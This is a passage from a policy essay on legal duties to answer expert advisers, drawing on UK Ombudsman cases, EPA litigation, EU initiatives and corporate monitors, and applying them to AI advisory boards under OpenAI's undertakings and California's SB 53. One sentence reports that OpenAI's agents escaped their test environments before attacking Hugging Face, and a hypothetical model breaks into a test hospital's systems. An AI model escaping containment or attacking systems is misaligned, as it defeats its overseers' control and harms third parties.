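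The objection has force even when ministers are free to refuse. An adviser who can demand a public answer gets to choose what ministers must talk about. Answering three hundred recommendations a year takes up time that officials could spend on the programme people voted for. Because a refusal gives the opposition a headline, a minister might accept a recommendation she thinks is mistaken simply to avoid trouble, which would give the adviser power without the need to persuade her.

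Defenders of the duty reply that it leaves the decision with the government. In October 2023 the government rejected the Committee's advice on airport expansion and fossil fuels, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. It could do so because section 37 required only a response. It also claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the priority recommendations, mainly through policies it already had, so the publicity did not help only the Committee. The Committee seems content with this division of labour. In a UK Parliament transcript, one of its witnesses told MPs that some climate decisions "are political ones" and described the Committee's job as supplying sound evidence for them.

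Governments also owe these responses mostly to elected bodies. A minister lays the climate response before Parliament, an American president reports to Congress, and members of both can use the answer even if they dislike the advice. An elected Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, and a later one can repeal it. Beament reports that the Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to abandon net zero policies. If either party won an election, it could refuse the Committee's recommendations on its first day in office, though it would have to respond to them until it changed the law. The emissions caps would also bind it until Parliament changed them, but complaints about those caps are separate from complaints about the duty to respond.

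A duty to respond publicly also helps voters, who can judge a government for refusing advice only if they know about the advice and the refusal. A government may want to hide its refusals, but that is hard to defend as a democratic interest. A better objection is that responding takes officials' time, which a rule could address by requiring full reasons only for the most important recommendations.

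The reply is weaker when a rule requires a good reason for refusing. A newly elected minister may refuse a recommendation because her party campaigned against it. Under a duty to respond, she can say so, and voters can judge her reason. Under a presumption to follow, someone may ask whether an election promise is a good enough reason. If the minister decides, the presumption adds little beyond more careful wording, but if a court or the adviser decides, unelected people determine which political reasons count. A drafter can't fully avoid this problem, because a presumption is stronger only because it takes some of the choice away from the minister.

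The Welsh Commissioner's seven-year term makes the problem worse. Derek Walker, the second Commissioner, took office in 2023, so his term runs past the Senedd election of May 2026. Ministers elected in 2026 must start from a presumption in favour of advice from someone their predecessors appointed. One defence is that the Act exists to protect people too young to vote, whom a government focused on the next election may neglect. But anyone who defends the duty this way is arguing that elected politicians should be a little less free, and can no longer claim that it leaves them as free as before.

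The democratic objection to comply-or-explain rules applies in some places and not in others. Britain's financial regulators are unelected, so voters lose nothing when the Financial Policy Committee asks them for reasons. The objection is stronger against the European Systemic Risk Board, which can demand reasons from an elected government and then judge its explanation inadequate. Even then, the government can keep its policy if it is willing to accept the embarrassment.

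The Low Pay Commission's experience suggests a way to limit the difficulty. From 2015 the government gave it a target for the main rate, at first 60% of median earnings by 2020, and asked it to recommend how to get there. Ministers had settled the political question of how high the minimum wage should be, and the Commission advised on how fast to reach that level. It is easier to justify asking ministers for a good reason to depart from advice when the advisers are holding them to a goal they chose.

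An AI company can't rely much on the democratic objection, because the people its models could harm did not elect its directors, even if shareholders did. The company's better knowledge of its own product is a reason to leave it the final decision, but a weak reason for refusing to explain that decision. That knowledge is also a weaker argument than a minister's mandate against a presumption in favour of following recommendations.

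## Challenging a missing or bad answer in court

A minister who must answer a recommendation in Parliament may also have to defend that answer in court. A court that finds the answer unlawful can seldom order the minister to follow the recommendation, because the legislature gave the decision to the minister, not the court or the adviser. The court usually orders the minister to decide again, and the minister may then refuse a second time with better reasons.

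### What a judge can order

If an official with a statutory duty to answer says nothing, an English judge can make a mandatory order requiring an answer without dictating its content. American courts can likewise compel an agency to take a legally required step while leaving the content to the agency. In EU law, a person who wants to challenge an institution's silence must first call on it to act, and the institution then has two months to define its position. A refusal counts as a position, so it ends the complaint about silence, though the person may be able to challenge the refusal itself.

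Late answers rarely lead to a judgment because the answer usually arrives before the hearing, and by then a court can do little more than declare it late. Many late answers are also lawful. For example, when British ministers extend their own deadline for answering the Climate Change Committee, there are no grounds to sue them over the delay.

Most of the litigation is about allegedly bad answers. An English court can quash (cancel) such an answer and send the matter back. American courts call sending a matter back a remand, and they often leave the old decision in force in the meantime. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. This helps an official who was always going to refuse a recommendation, because she can argue that a properly reasoned answer would also have been no.

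### The ombudsman's findings and her recommendations

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration, meaning failures such as delay, neglect or misleading advice by government departments. The 1967 Act that created the office does not require ministers to accept her conclusions or even reply to them. Judges have defined ministers' duties to her through case law.

They did so in a case about lost pensions. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many company pension schemes closed without enough money to pay their members. Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* describes the Ombudsman's report of March 2006, which found that official leaflets had encouraged people to stay in such schemes without warning them of the risk. A 1996 leaflet said the government wanted to remove any worries about the safety of company pensions.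 The law behind it gave members a reasonable expectation of getting their money back, but no guarantee. The department rejected the Ombudsman's criticism, saying readers of a short introductory leaflet should have looked for details of their own scheme.

In the Court of Appeal, the Ombudsman argued that ministers had to accept her findings unless a court quashed them. The judges rejected this, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*. They also rejected the department's argument that a minister could prefer his own view as long as it was rational. In February 2008 Sir John Chadwick, who gave the leading judgment, held that a minister needs a cogent reason for rejecting a finding, beyond preferring his own opinion. The defence of the leaflet did not meet that test.

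The Ombudsman had also recommended that the government consider restoring the lost pensions. The judges held that a minister has to justify refusing to do so "in the parliamentary arena". A court would intervene only if the refusal were irrational, which is hard to prove in decisions about public spending.

Suppose the invented developer's advisory board finds that the new model broke into the test hospital's computers in 14 of 50 attempts, and recommends delaying the launch. If a minister were deciding, she would need a cogent reason to dispute this finding, such as a fault in the test. She could accept the finding and still refuse the recommended delay for any rational reason, including cost.

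There are good reasons for this difference. The Ombudsman has spent years collecting evidence, and the department that wants to reject her finding is the one she investigated. She has no similar advantage in deciding whether pensioners should get money that could otherwise go to hospitals. In an annual report, she welcomed the ruling as reinforcing her constitutional position, even though she had lost her main argument.

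The ruling did not restore anyone's pension. Ministers had announced in December 2007, two months before the ruling, that an assistance scheme would pay 90% of what members had built up. The litigation, by then under way, may have encouraged them, but so did a long public campaign.

A year later the High Court applied the same distinction in a case brought by a group representing about 21,000 policyholders of Equitable Life, an insurance company that had nearly collapsed. The Ombudsman had found that regulators failed the policyholders and had recommended a compensation scheme. The government rejected some of her findings and chose a narrower scheme. It appointed Sir John Chadwick, the judge from the pensions case, to advise on the payments.

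In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury*, the judges considered the government's rejection of the findings separately from its rejection of the recommended scheme and from Chadwick's terms of reference. They applied the cogent-reasons test directly only to the rejection of the findings. The policyholders won part of their case on the findings, but Out-Law News' *Equitable Life policyholders claim court victory* reports that the court found too little reason to overturn the government's own payment scheme.

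HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of Equitable Life* records that the Treasury then changed Chadwick's instructions in response to the judgment. He now had to work from more of the Ombudsman's findings, which was a gain. The larger change came after the 2010 election, when a new government legislated for payments and set aside about £1.5 billion.

### The same refusal, twice

The dispute over women's state pension age shows what can result from retaking a decision. A 1995 law began raising the age for women from 60 to match men's. In March 2024 the Ombudsman reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had caused injustice by being too slow to write to women born in the 1950s. She proposed compensation of between £1,000 and £2,950 each.

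In December 2024 the minister, Liz Kendall, accepted that the letters should have gone out earlier but refused to pay. A campaign group, Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI), sued, arguing that her reasons were not cogent. The High Court was due to hear the case in December 2025, but on 11 November Kendall's successor, Pat McFadden, announced that he would retake the decision. Officials had not shown Kendall research from 2007 on how people responded to official letters about their pensions. WASPI says the study emerged because of its lawsuit. Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented the group, reports that McFadden accepted that Kendall's decision could not stand.

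The parties settled days before the hearing. Ministers undertook to use their "best endeavours" to decide again by 24 February 2026, according to IFA Magazine's *Victory for WASPI campaigners, as Ministers settle judicial review*. WASPI had already worried that ministers might reissue the same refusal, as Pensions Age's *High Court schedules urgent hearing ahead of WASPI judicial review* reported.

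The government refused again on 29 January 2026, but gave fuller reasons. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's (PHSO) Investigation* (2026), McFadden relied on the rediscovered study, whose omission had undone the first refusal. The study had concluded that pension forecast letters made a negligible difference to what people knew. He also argued that most of the women already knew that the pension age was rising. He said that a scheme limited to those who had suffered injustice would be impractical and that a flat payment to everyone could cost up to £10.3 billion, according to The Independent's *Waspi women denied compensation for second time*.

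WASPI went back to court, Croucher reported in May 2026 in *Bindmans Leads New Judicial Review On WASPI Claim*. Its strongest argument seems to be that ministers answered only half of the finding. WASPI says in *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) that the Ombudsman identified two kinds of injustice: some women lost the chance to make different plans, and women also lost control over their finances because nobody had told them the facts. McFadden's point about unread letters might answer the complaint about plans. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about control if, as WASPI argues, a woman can suffer that injustice even when an earlier letter would not have changed her choices.

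WASPI also says that ministers did not raise some of their reasons during the Ombudsman's investigation or in the first refusal. A new decision may rest on new reasons, so this does not defeat the government's case, but it does make ministers look as if they went looking for reasons to support a decision they had already made.

By mid-August a judge had yet to decide whether the claim was arguable enough for a full hearing. The claim was still in progress on 20 October 2026, when a minister estimated the legal costs at about £120,000 plus VAT (UK Parliament, *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026). WASPI tells its donors that the court cannot order compensation, and that the present government would be unlikely to pay even if WASPI won. A win would mainly stop ministers from relying again on any reasons the court had ruled unlawful.

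### The American air-quality committee

The Clean Air Act writes into law a duty that English judges had to infer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on pollutants such as ozone and fine particles, with advice from a committee of seven outside members. If a proposed limit differs "in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the agency must explain why (D.C. Circuit (2002) quotes the duty in full). Anyone challenging a limit in court can therefore cite this duty.

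The Act requires two kinds of limit. A primary standard protects health with an adequate margin of safety, and a secondary standard protects public welfare, including crops, forests and clear views. The committee's advice has been decisive in some cases and only part of the context in others.

| Limit and year of ruling | What the committee wanted | Ruling | Did its advice decide the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
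| Fine particles, health (2009) | An annual limit of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre; the EPA kept 15 | Sent back | In part, together with health evidence and the views of EPA staff |
| Fine particles, visibility (2009) | A separate limit measured over part of a day | Sent back | Not mainly; the EPA had not said how much visibility the law required it to protect |
| Ozone, health (2013) | 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million; the EPA chose 0.075 | Upheld | No; the EPA could depart from the advice because its basis was unclear |
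| Ozone, welfare (2013) | A separate limit based on exposure over a growing season | Sent back | No; the EPA had again not said what level of protection it needed |
| Ozone, welfare (2019) | An assessment based on exposure in single years | Sent back | Yes; the EPA had not justified averaging over three years |

In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the court found EPA's fine-particle limits "unsupported by adequately reasoned decisionmaking" in several respects. According to Columbia Law School's summary of the case, the agency had not explained how its annual limit dealt with the dangers of short-term exposure, or with evidence of illness from long-term exposure. *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), a post on the law professors' blog Legal Planet, stressed how much weight the views of the committee and the agency's staff carried, although the agency's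 leaders had overruled both. The farming and pork producers' groups that also sued lost their challenge, which concerned coarse dust.

In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), every member of the advisory committee had wanted a tighter health limit for ozone than the one the EPA adopted. The judges said that if the committee had reached a scientific conclusion that people were likely to suffer harm at 0.070 parts per million, the EPA would have needed to justify its doubts about the science. But the committee had not made clear whether its recommended range rested on such a conclusion or on a judgement about how cautious to be. The EPA could answer a judgement about caution with a different judgement of its own.

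This is close to the English distinction between a finding and a recommendation, although the American statute mentions only recommendations. It also gives advisers a reason to state their evidence. An agency can easily refuse a committee's advice if the committee writes only that "the limit should be no higher than 0.070". If the committee writes that three studies show damaged lungs at 0.070, and then recommends the limit, the agency has to address the studies.

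The secondary limit failed for a different reason, according to Justia's *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The EPA had never determined what level of protection public welfare required. That omission would have been unlawful even if the committee had said nothing.

Remands move slowly. The court rejected the annual particle limit in February 2009, and the EPA adopted a new one of 12 micrograms in December 2012, after states and health groups had sued again over the delay. The old limit applied throughout. The court also sent the ozone limit for welfare back to the EPA in 2013, and sent back a revised version in 2019.

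A published explanation can also stay on record after the official who wrote it leaves office. In 2020 the committee split over whether to lower the particle limit, and the EPA's Administrator kept it at 12. A later committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and most of its members recommended between 8 and 10. In 2024 a new Administrator chose 9, and industry groups and several states sued. After another change of government, the EPA asked the court to strike down the limit of 9.

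The judges refused in 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw), they counted the committee's unanimous view among the reasons that adequately explained the change from 12. They noted that one member who had earlier supported 12 had changed position because of the new evidence. The new leadership could still replace the limit, but only through a new rulemaking in which it explained its choice.

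An agency that follows its advisers is therefore safer in court than one that overrules them. This encourages the agency to listen, but it also encourages a new EPA Administrator, who appoints the committee, to pick different advisers. The EPA dismissed the whole committee in 2021, under President Biden, and again in 2025, under President Trump.

### A million signatures and a reasoned no

The European Citizens' Initiative lets a million EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission must hear the organisers and then publish its conclusions, any action it intends to take, and its reasons. Since 2020 it has had six months to do this, up from three.

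One early initiative, One of Us, asked the EU to stop funding work that destroys human embryos and collected about 1.7 million signatures. The Commission declined to propose anything in May 2014, and the organisers, led by Grégor Puppinck, argued that such a large petition obliged it to act. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Puppinck* (C-418/18 P) in December 2019. The EU treaties let the Commission decide whether to propose a law, and an initiative only invites it to use that power.

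The court accepted that organisers can challenge the Commission's answer. Judges will check whether it gives adequate reasons and whether it contains a manifest error, meaning a mistake so plain that no reasonable assessment could include it. The organisers lost on both grounds after waiting more than five years for the judgment, which left the Commission free to refuse.

The organisers of another initiative, Minority SafePack, which sought EU measures to protect national and linguistic minorities, won one case over the Commission's reasons and lost another. In 2013 the Commission refused to register the initiative, saying that parts of it fell outside the Commission's powers. The General Court annulled that refusal in 2017 because the Commission had not said which of the eleven proposals fell outside its powers, or why. The Commission then registered nine of them, and the organisers collected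 more than a million signatures.

In January 2021 the Commission answered all nine proposals and concluded that it did not need to propose new laws, largely because existing EU measures and programmes served the purpose. The General Court upheld that answer in November 2022 (T-158/21), and the Court of Justice dismissed the organisers' appeal. The answer was sufficient because it dealt with each proposal in enough detail for the organisers to understand the Commission's position and contest it.

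The organisers won on a question of law, whether a proposal fell within the Commission's powers, but lost on the political choice of whether Europe needed more legislation. The 2021 answer resembles Meta's "Work Meta Already Does" and shows how such an answer can survive in court. If the reply names measures that exist, judges will not usually ask whether the measures are good enough.

### Where the duty comes from, and who can enforce it

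Courts find it easiest to enforce a duty that is set out in statute. Where there is no such duty, a claimant has to persuade a judge that the adviser's position gives the advice some legal weight. The cogent-reasons test was based on the fact that an Act of Parliament created the Ombudsman's office. A review that an authority commissions for itself has no such statutory basis.

The High Court's *APPG v FCA* (2025) concerned a review of that kind. British banks had sold small businesses tens of thousands of products meant to protect them against rising interest rates, and many customers lost money when rates fell. The regulator and the banks agreed a compensation scheme that excluded customers the regulator considered sophisticated. The regulator later asked an independent lawyer, John Swift, to review its actions, and he criticised the exclusion. In December 2021 the regulator, by then the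 Financial Conduct Authority, replied that it disagreed and would not seek more compensation.

A group of parliamentarians sued. The judge who let the case go ahead thought it raised a question of general importance about whether continued disagreement on the merits was legally enough to justify rejecting an independent reviewer's conclusion. The High Court dismissed the claim in March 2025. A government that sets up an AI advisory panel without legislation should expect to have similar freedom to reject the panel's conclusions, unless it promises more.

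The claimant must also be entitled to sue. English courts require a sufficient interest and accept fairly readily that campaign groups have one. WASPI says nobody has disputed its right to bring its claim. American federal courts require an actual or imminent injury, which farmers, states and people with asthma can show when the EPA changes a limit. Injury would be harder to show if an agency ignored general advice on how to test AI models, because nobody could say yet whom the omission would hurt.

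The advisers did not bring any of these cases. The Ombudsman filed submissions defending her report in the WASPI litigation, but she depends on campaigners with enough money to start a claim. A drafter could give the advisory body its own right to sue over a missing answer. The nuclear safety board has a right that is cheaper to use than suing: it can reaffirm a rejected recommendation without going to court.

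### Does litigation make answers worse?

An official who expects a lawsuit may let lawyers write the answer. The lawyers will avoid admissions and add every reason that might hold up in court, including some that nobody considered when making the decision. The government's second refusal to WASPI is longer and harder to attack than the first. The campaigners call it "ever more sophisticated excuses", and even someone who agrees with the government can see that it learned from a year of litigation where its first answer was weak.

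Litigation is also expensive. WASPI's legal bill for the case that settled was £364,506, and its solicitors alone recorded 782 hours. The government paid £180,000 of that bill as well as its own lawyers. Advisers can be sued too. WASPI had earlier sued the Ombudsman for defining the injustice to the women too narrowly, and won at an early stage. Advisers who fear such claims will presumably write more defensively.

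But WASPI's lawsuit also uncovered the most useful evidence in the dispute, the study that officials had not shown the minister. No one could have found it by reading her answer. In England, a public authority facing judicial review has to be candid about how it reached its decision, which usually means disclosing the advice its ministers received. The risk of later disclosure gives officials a reason to show the minister awkward evidence the first time, and makes keeping no minutes riskier. In *APPG v FCA*, the judge examined whether the regulator's records from the time were adequate.

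The objection is therefore stronger against courts that judge the quality of every reason than against courts that check only whether the authority answered, whether it addressed each finding, and whether the decision-maker saw the relevant evidence. An honest official can pass those tests without a lawyer writing every sentence. These tests would also have exposed the worst faults in the cases here, such as the Commission's failure to say which of eleven proposals it was rejecting.

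Courts are still a poor remedy when a decision is urgent. The judgment on Equitable Life came about nine months after the government's answer, which was quick for such a case. On that timetable, an AI model released three weeks after the answer would have been on the market for about eight months before the judgment. A judge can suspend a decision in an emergency while the case continues, but the claimant has to justify the suspension before the court has heard the full argument.

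### Why an AI company is mostly out of reach

Judicial review exists to control public power. The leading English case on its limits is *Datafin* (1987). The Court of Appeal held that courts could review the Takeover Panel, a private body that regulated company takeovers with the government's support. The judges considered what the panel did as well as who had created it. In 1993 the same court declined to review the Jockey Club, which controlled British horse racing, because its power over a racehorse owner came from his agreement to its rules.

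A developer deciding when to release its own model is selling a product and sets no rules for an industry on the government's behalf, so an English court would almost certainly refuse to review its answer to its advisory board. The result is the same under American law, because the statute under which courts review administrative decisions covers federal agencies. The EU's courts, similarly, review the acts of EU institutions.

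A court could review some of a company's work. If a government hired an AI developer to decide who receives a welfare payment, a court might treat those decisions as a public function, but that would not make the developer's launch of a chatbot reviewable.

Claimants can sometimes sue the regulator instead of the company. The parliamentarians in *APPG v FCA* sued the authority that had declined to make the banks that sold the products pay more. If a law required AI companies to send their answers to a regulator, and the regulator ignored an empty one, a court could examine the regulator's decision. The court would probably give the regulator a good deal of latitude, and would normally do no more than order it to look at the answer again. To enforce the duty against the company itself, a claimant would need a right under a statute or a contract, and a court or arbitrator with the power to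 hear the claim.

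## How companies can be bound to answer

A company's promise to answer its advisers is binding only if someone else can enforce it. The enforcer could be a prosecutor, a trade union, a state attorney general or a consumer agency, and their powers over the company differ considerably.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to defer a prosecution | The prosecutor | A trial on charges already on file |
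| Contract with an arbitration clause, such as the Bangladesh Accord | The other parties to the contract | Whatever the arbitrators award |
| Undertaking to a state attorney general, such as OpenAI's | The attorney general | Whatever a court orders |
| Safety framework published under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public promise to consumers | Consumer agencies, state attorneys general and sometimes customers | Often an order first, and large fines for breaking the order |

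Nobody designed these instruments for AI advisory boards, and only the first usually sets out how a company must answer a recommendation.

### Monitors with a prosecutor behind them

American prosecutors who accuse a company of a crime such as bribery sometimes agree to hold off on prosecuting if the company reforms. Under these deferred prosecution agreements, described in Washington Legal Foundation's *Efforts to Expose Corporate Monitors' Reports* (2018), the government files the charges in court with the company's consent and defers them for as long as the company complies. Many agreements also require the company to hire a government-approved independent monitor to report on its progress.

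The monitor's recommendations usually go through five steps:

1. The monitor reports to the company and the prosecutors, with recommendations.
2. The company must adopt each recommendation unless it objects in writing within a fixed time, often 60 days.
3. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.
4. The company and the monitor try to agree. If they fail, they take the dispute to the prosecutors.
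5. The prosecutors weigh the recommendation against the company's reasons when they decide whether it has kept the agreement.

A model clause that the Department of Justice suggests to its prosecutors lets a company object to a recommendation it finds impractical, too burdensome, too expensive or "otherwise inadvisable". The last ground covers almost anything, but a company that objects must offer an alternative "designed to achieve the same objective or purpose", so it cannot simply say no.

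This is a stronger presumption to follow than the Welsh one, because the prosecutor, not the company, decides whether the company's reason is good enough. Silence counts as acceptance, which is less risky for rules on who may approve a payment to a foreign agent than for a technical change to an AI model.

Prosecutors sometimes act on a breach. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, accepted a monitor in a 2019 agreement over bribery. In 2023, after prosecutors accused it of withholding information, it pleaded guilty to the deferred charges and agreed to pay a further $206 million. The breach did not concern a monitor's recommendation, but prosecutors could have pursued the same charges if Ericsson had refused to deal with one.

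The pressure depends on a suspected crime and ends when the agreement does, usually after about three years. Prosecutors also decide whether to ask for a monitor. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* tells them to tailor the monitor's work when they do. An AI company that has broken no law would have little reason to accept such terms, though one settling a case over a hacking incident might accept them.

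### Fashion brands that agreed to arbitration

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. The next month, global clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord covered factories with 2.5 million workers, according to *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* by IndustriALL, one of the two union federations behind the agreement. Engineers inspected the factories, and the brands had to make their suppliers repair any faults by fixed deadlines. The brands also agreed to binding arbitration if the unions accused them of breaking the Accord.

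The unions used that right against two brands in 2016 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor negotiated terms that would let suppliers afford the work (Freshfields, *Arbitrations commenced by workers' unions under the 2013 Bangladesh Accord*). In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims.

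Both cases were settled without a decision on whether a brand had broken the Accord. The first brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The second settled in January 2018 and, according to IndustriALL, agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting the unions' work with supply-chain workers. The repair money averages at most about $13,300 a factory. In July 2018 the arbitrators closed both cases, and IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the brands had met all the terms and paid more than $2.3 million towards making factories safer.

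The sums were modest for global brands, but the unions got two companies to pay without persuading a government to act. They could do this because they were parties to the contract and had their own reasons to enforce it. The American law firm Covington & Burling also represented them for free. An AI company's advisory board usually has no such contract, and its members may not want to sue the company that appoints them. A trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board could sign a contract on the board's behalf, but this would help only if the trustees were willing to enforce it.

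The Accord set deadlines for repairs, so the unions could complain that a factory was still unsafe. Under a duty to respond, a board could complain only that it had not received a proper answer. That is a narrower claim, but an arbitrator could decide it faster because engineers would not have to inspect 150 buildings.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and in October 2025 reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, oversee charities. They could have objected to the reorganisation, and they used that power to obtain promises from OpenAI.

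Several of these concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit and the company will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

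The committee can make binding decisions, so it does not need others to have a duty to respond to it. A committee like this at the invented developer could stop the launch until the model passed the hospital test. Neither agreement requires OpenAI to answer outside advisers such as its well-being council.

One of the promises could still affect what OpenAI may say in such an answer. It requires the company's directors, on safety and security, to consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. If the directors rejected a safety recommendation because a delay would reduce sales, their published reason would be evidence that they had broken this promise.

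Under the memorandum, disputes between OpenAI and California go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general made their decision not to object depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. OpenAI's advisers and users did not sign the memorandum, and it gives them no right to sue.

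The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally asked for two model delays, had caused others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by lawyers at two advocacy groups, quotes his testimony. Outsiders learned this only through the lawsuit. They still cannot tell which decisions the committee has a right to approve, because OpenAI has not published the contract that grants that right.

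The groups also point out that all the other nonprofit directors still sat on the company's board in September, and that they could find no staff assigned to the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew that the company's agents had been escaping their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring, so its suspicions deserve some caution. But OpenAI could answer the complaint about the contract by publishing it. The public can learn less from a committee with a veto than from a weaker board whose recommendations the company has to answer openly.

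### Putting the duty into a safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) may make a company's own promises legally enforceable. It applies to large frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

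Suppose the invented developer promises in its framework to answer its advisory board within 60 days, then ignores a recommendation. On a plain reading, it has failed to comply with the framework. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a procedure for answering outside advisers fits that description. A framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and how its internal governance ensures that it follows the framework. I think this reading is sound, though no court appears to have tested it.

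It covers less than it seems to, because the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The invented board's test checks whether the model will help people break into a hospital's computers. Because people would direct that attack, the recommendation might fall outside the Act however many patients died. A developer could still promise to answer advice on any subject, but the attorney general might be able to enforce that promise only for catastrophic risk.

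The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Several unanswered recommendations might count as several violations, but the Act has no rule for counting them.

A developer can also rewrite its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On 1 March, when the board's recommendation arrives, the invented developer could remove its duty to respond. It could then launch on 22 March and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the developer until then, but the Act does not settle whether it did.

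It also gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI can hardly violate this provision, because it permits consultation without requiring it. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. OpenAI may have wanted one simple text for two legal systems, but a lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would have divided the material in much the same way.

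SB 53 could penalize some false answers even without a duty to respond. The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer publicly told its board that a model had passed a test of autonomous hacking when it had failed, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a difficult test should not be penalized. A company can also avoid the risk of a penalty by not answering, unless it has a duty to respond.

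Congress could still remove this option, because a federal law can preempt (override) SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned in June that one draft bill could preempt several state laws on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill introduced in July, would have kept states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A duty to answer advisers does not clearly fall under any of these, but the rule that a developer must publish and follow a framework probably counts as risk disclosure. If that rule were preempted, SB 53 would no longer penalize a developer for breaking a duty written into its framework.

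On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a rewrite that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. A December 2025 presidential order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but it has to persuade a court.

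### Broken promises to the public

A company that promises to answer its advisers and then ignores them may also have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. State attorneys general have similar powers. In California, customers can also sue if they lost money or property because of the practice.

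A claimant would usually have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A parent might choose a chatbot because its maker says that experts on teenagers' mental health advise the company, but fewer parents would choose it because the maker promised to answer those experts within 60 days. The claim would be stronger if the company had advertised its answers as a safety feature.

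A company may pay little the first time it breaks a promise. In 2012 Facebook settled a Federal Trade Commission case over its privacy promises without paying a fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the commission's claim that it had broken the resulting order. An AI company under an order to answer its advisers could also have to pay heavily for ignoring them, but the commission would first have to win or settle a case about an earlier broken promise.

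Consumer law, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. OpenAI promised to share the results of its well-being council's work but gave no date, so nobody can say when it will have broken that promise. But consumer law would probably survive federal preemption. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law.

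### A model clause

In a contract, the company and the board can choose the subjects it covers, the penalty and the exit terms. The clause below is for an agreement between an AI company and a trust acting for its advisory board. The trust would sign because the advisers may not be able to enforce a contract as a group.

1. Scope. This clause covers written recommendations that the Board adopts by majority vote about the safety of a named model, product or practice. The Board may adopt up to 20 a year. The Company shall give the Board 30 days' notice of any major release.
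2. Deadline. The Company shall publish its answer within 60 days of the day the Board sends the recommendation. If the recommendation concerns a release planned within 90 days, the Company shall publish within seven days whether it will keep the planned date, and why. It shall not make the release before then.
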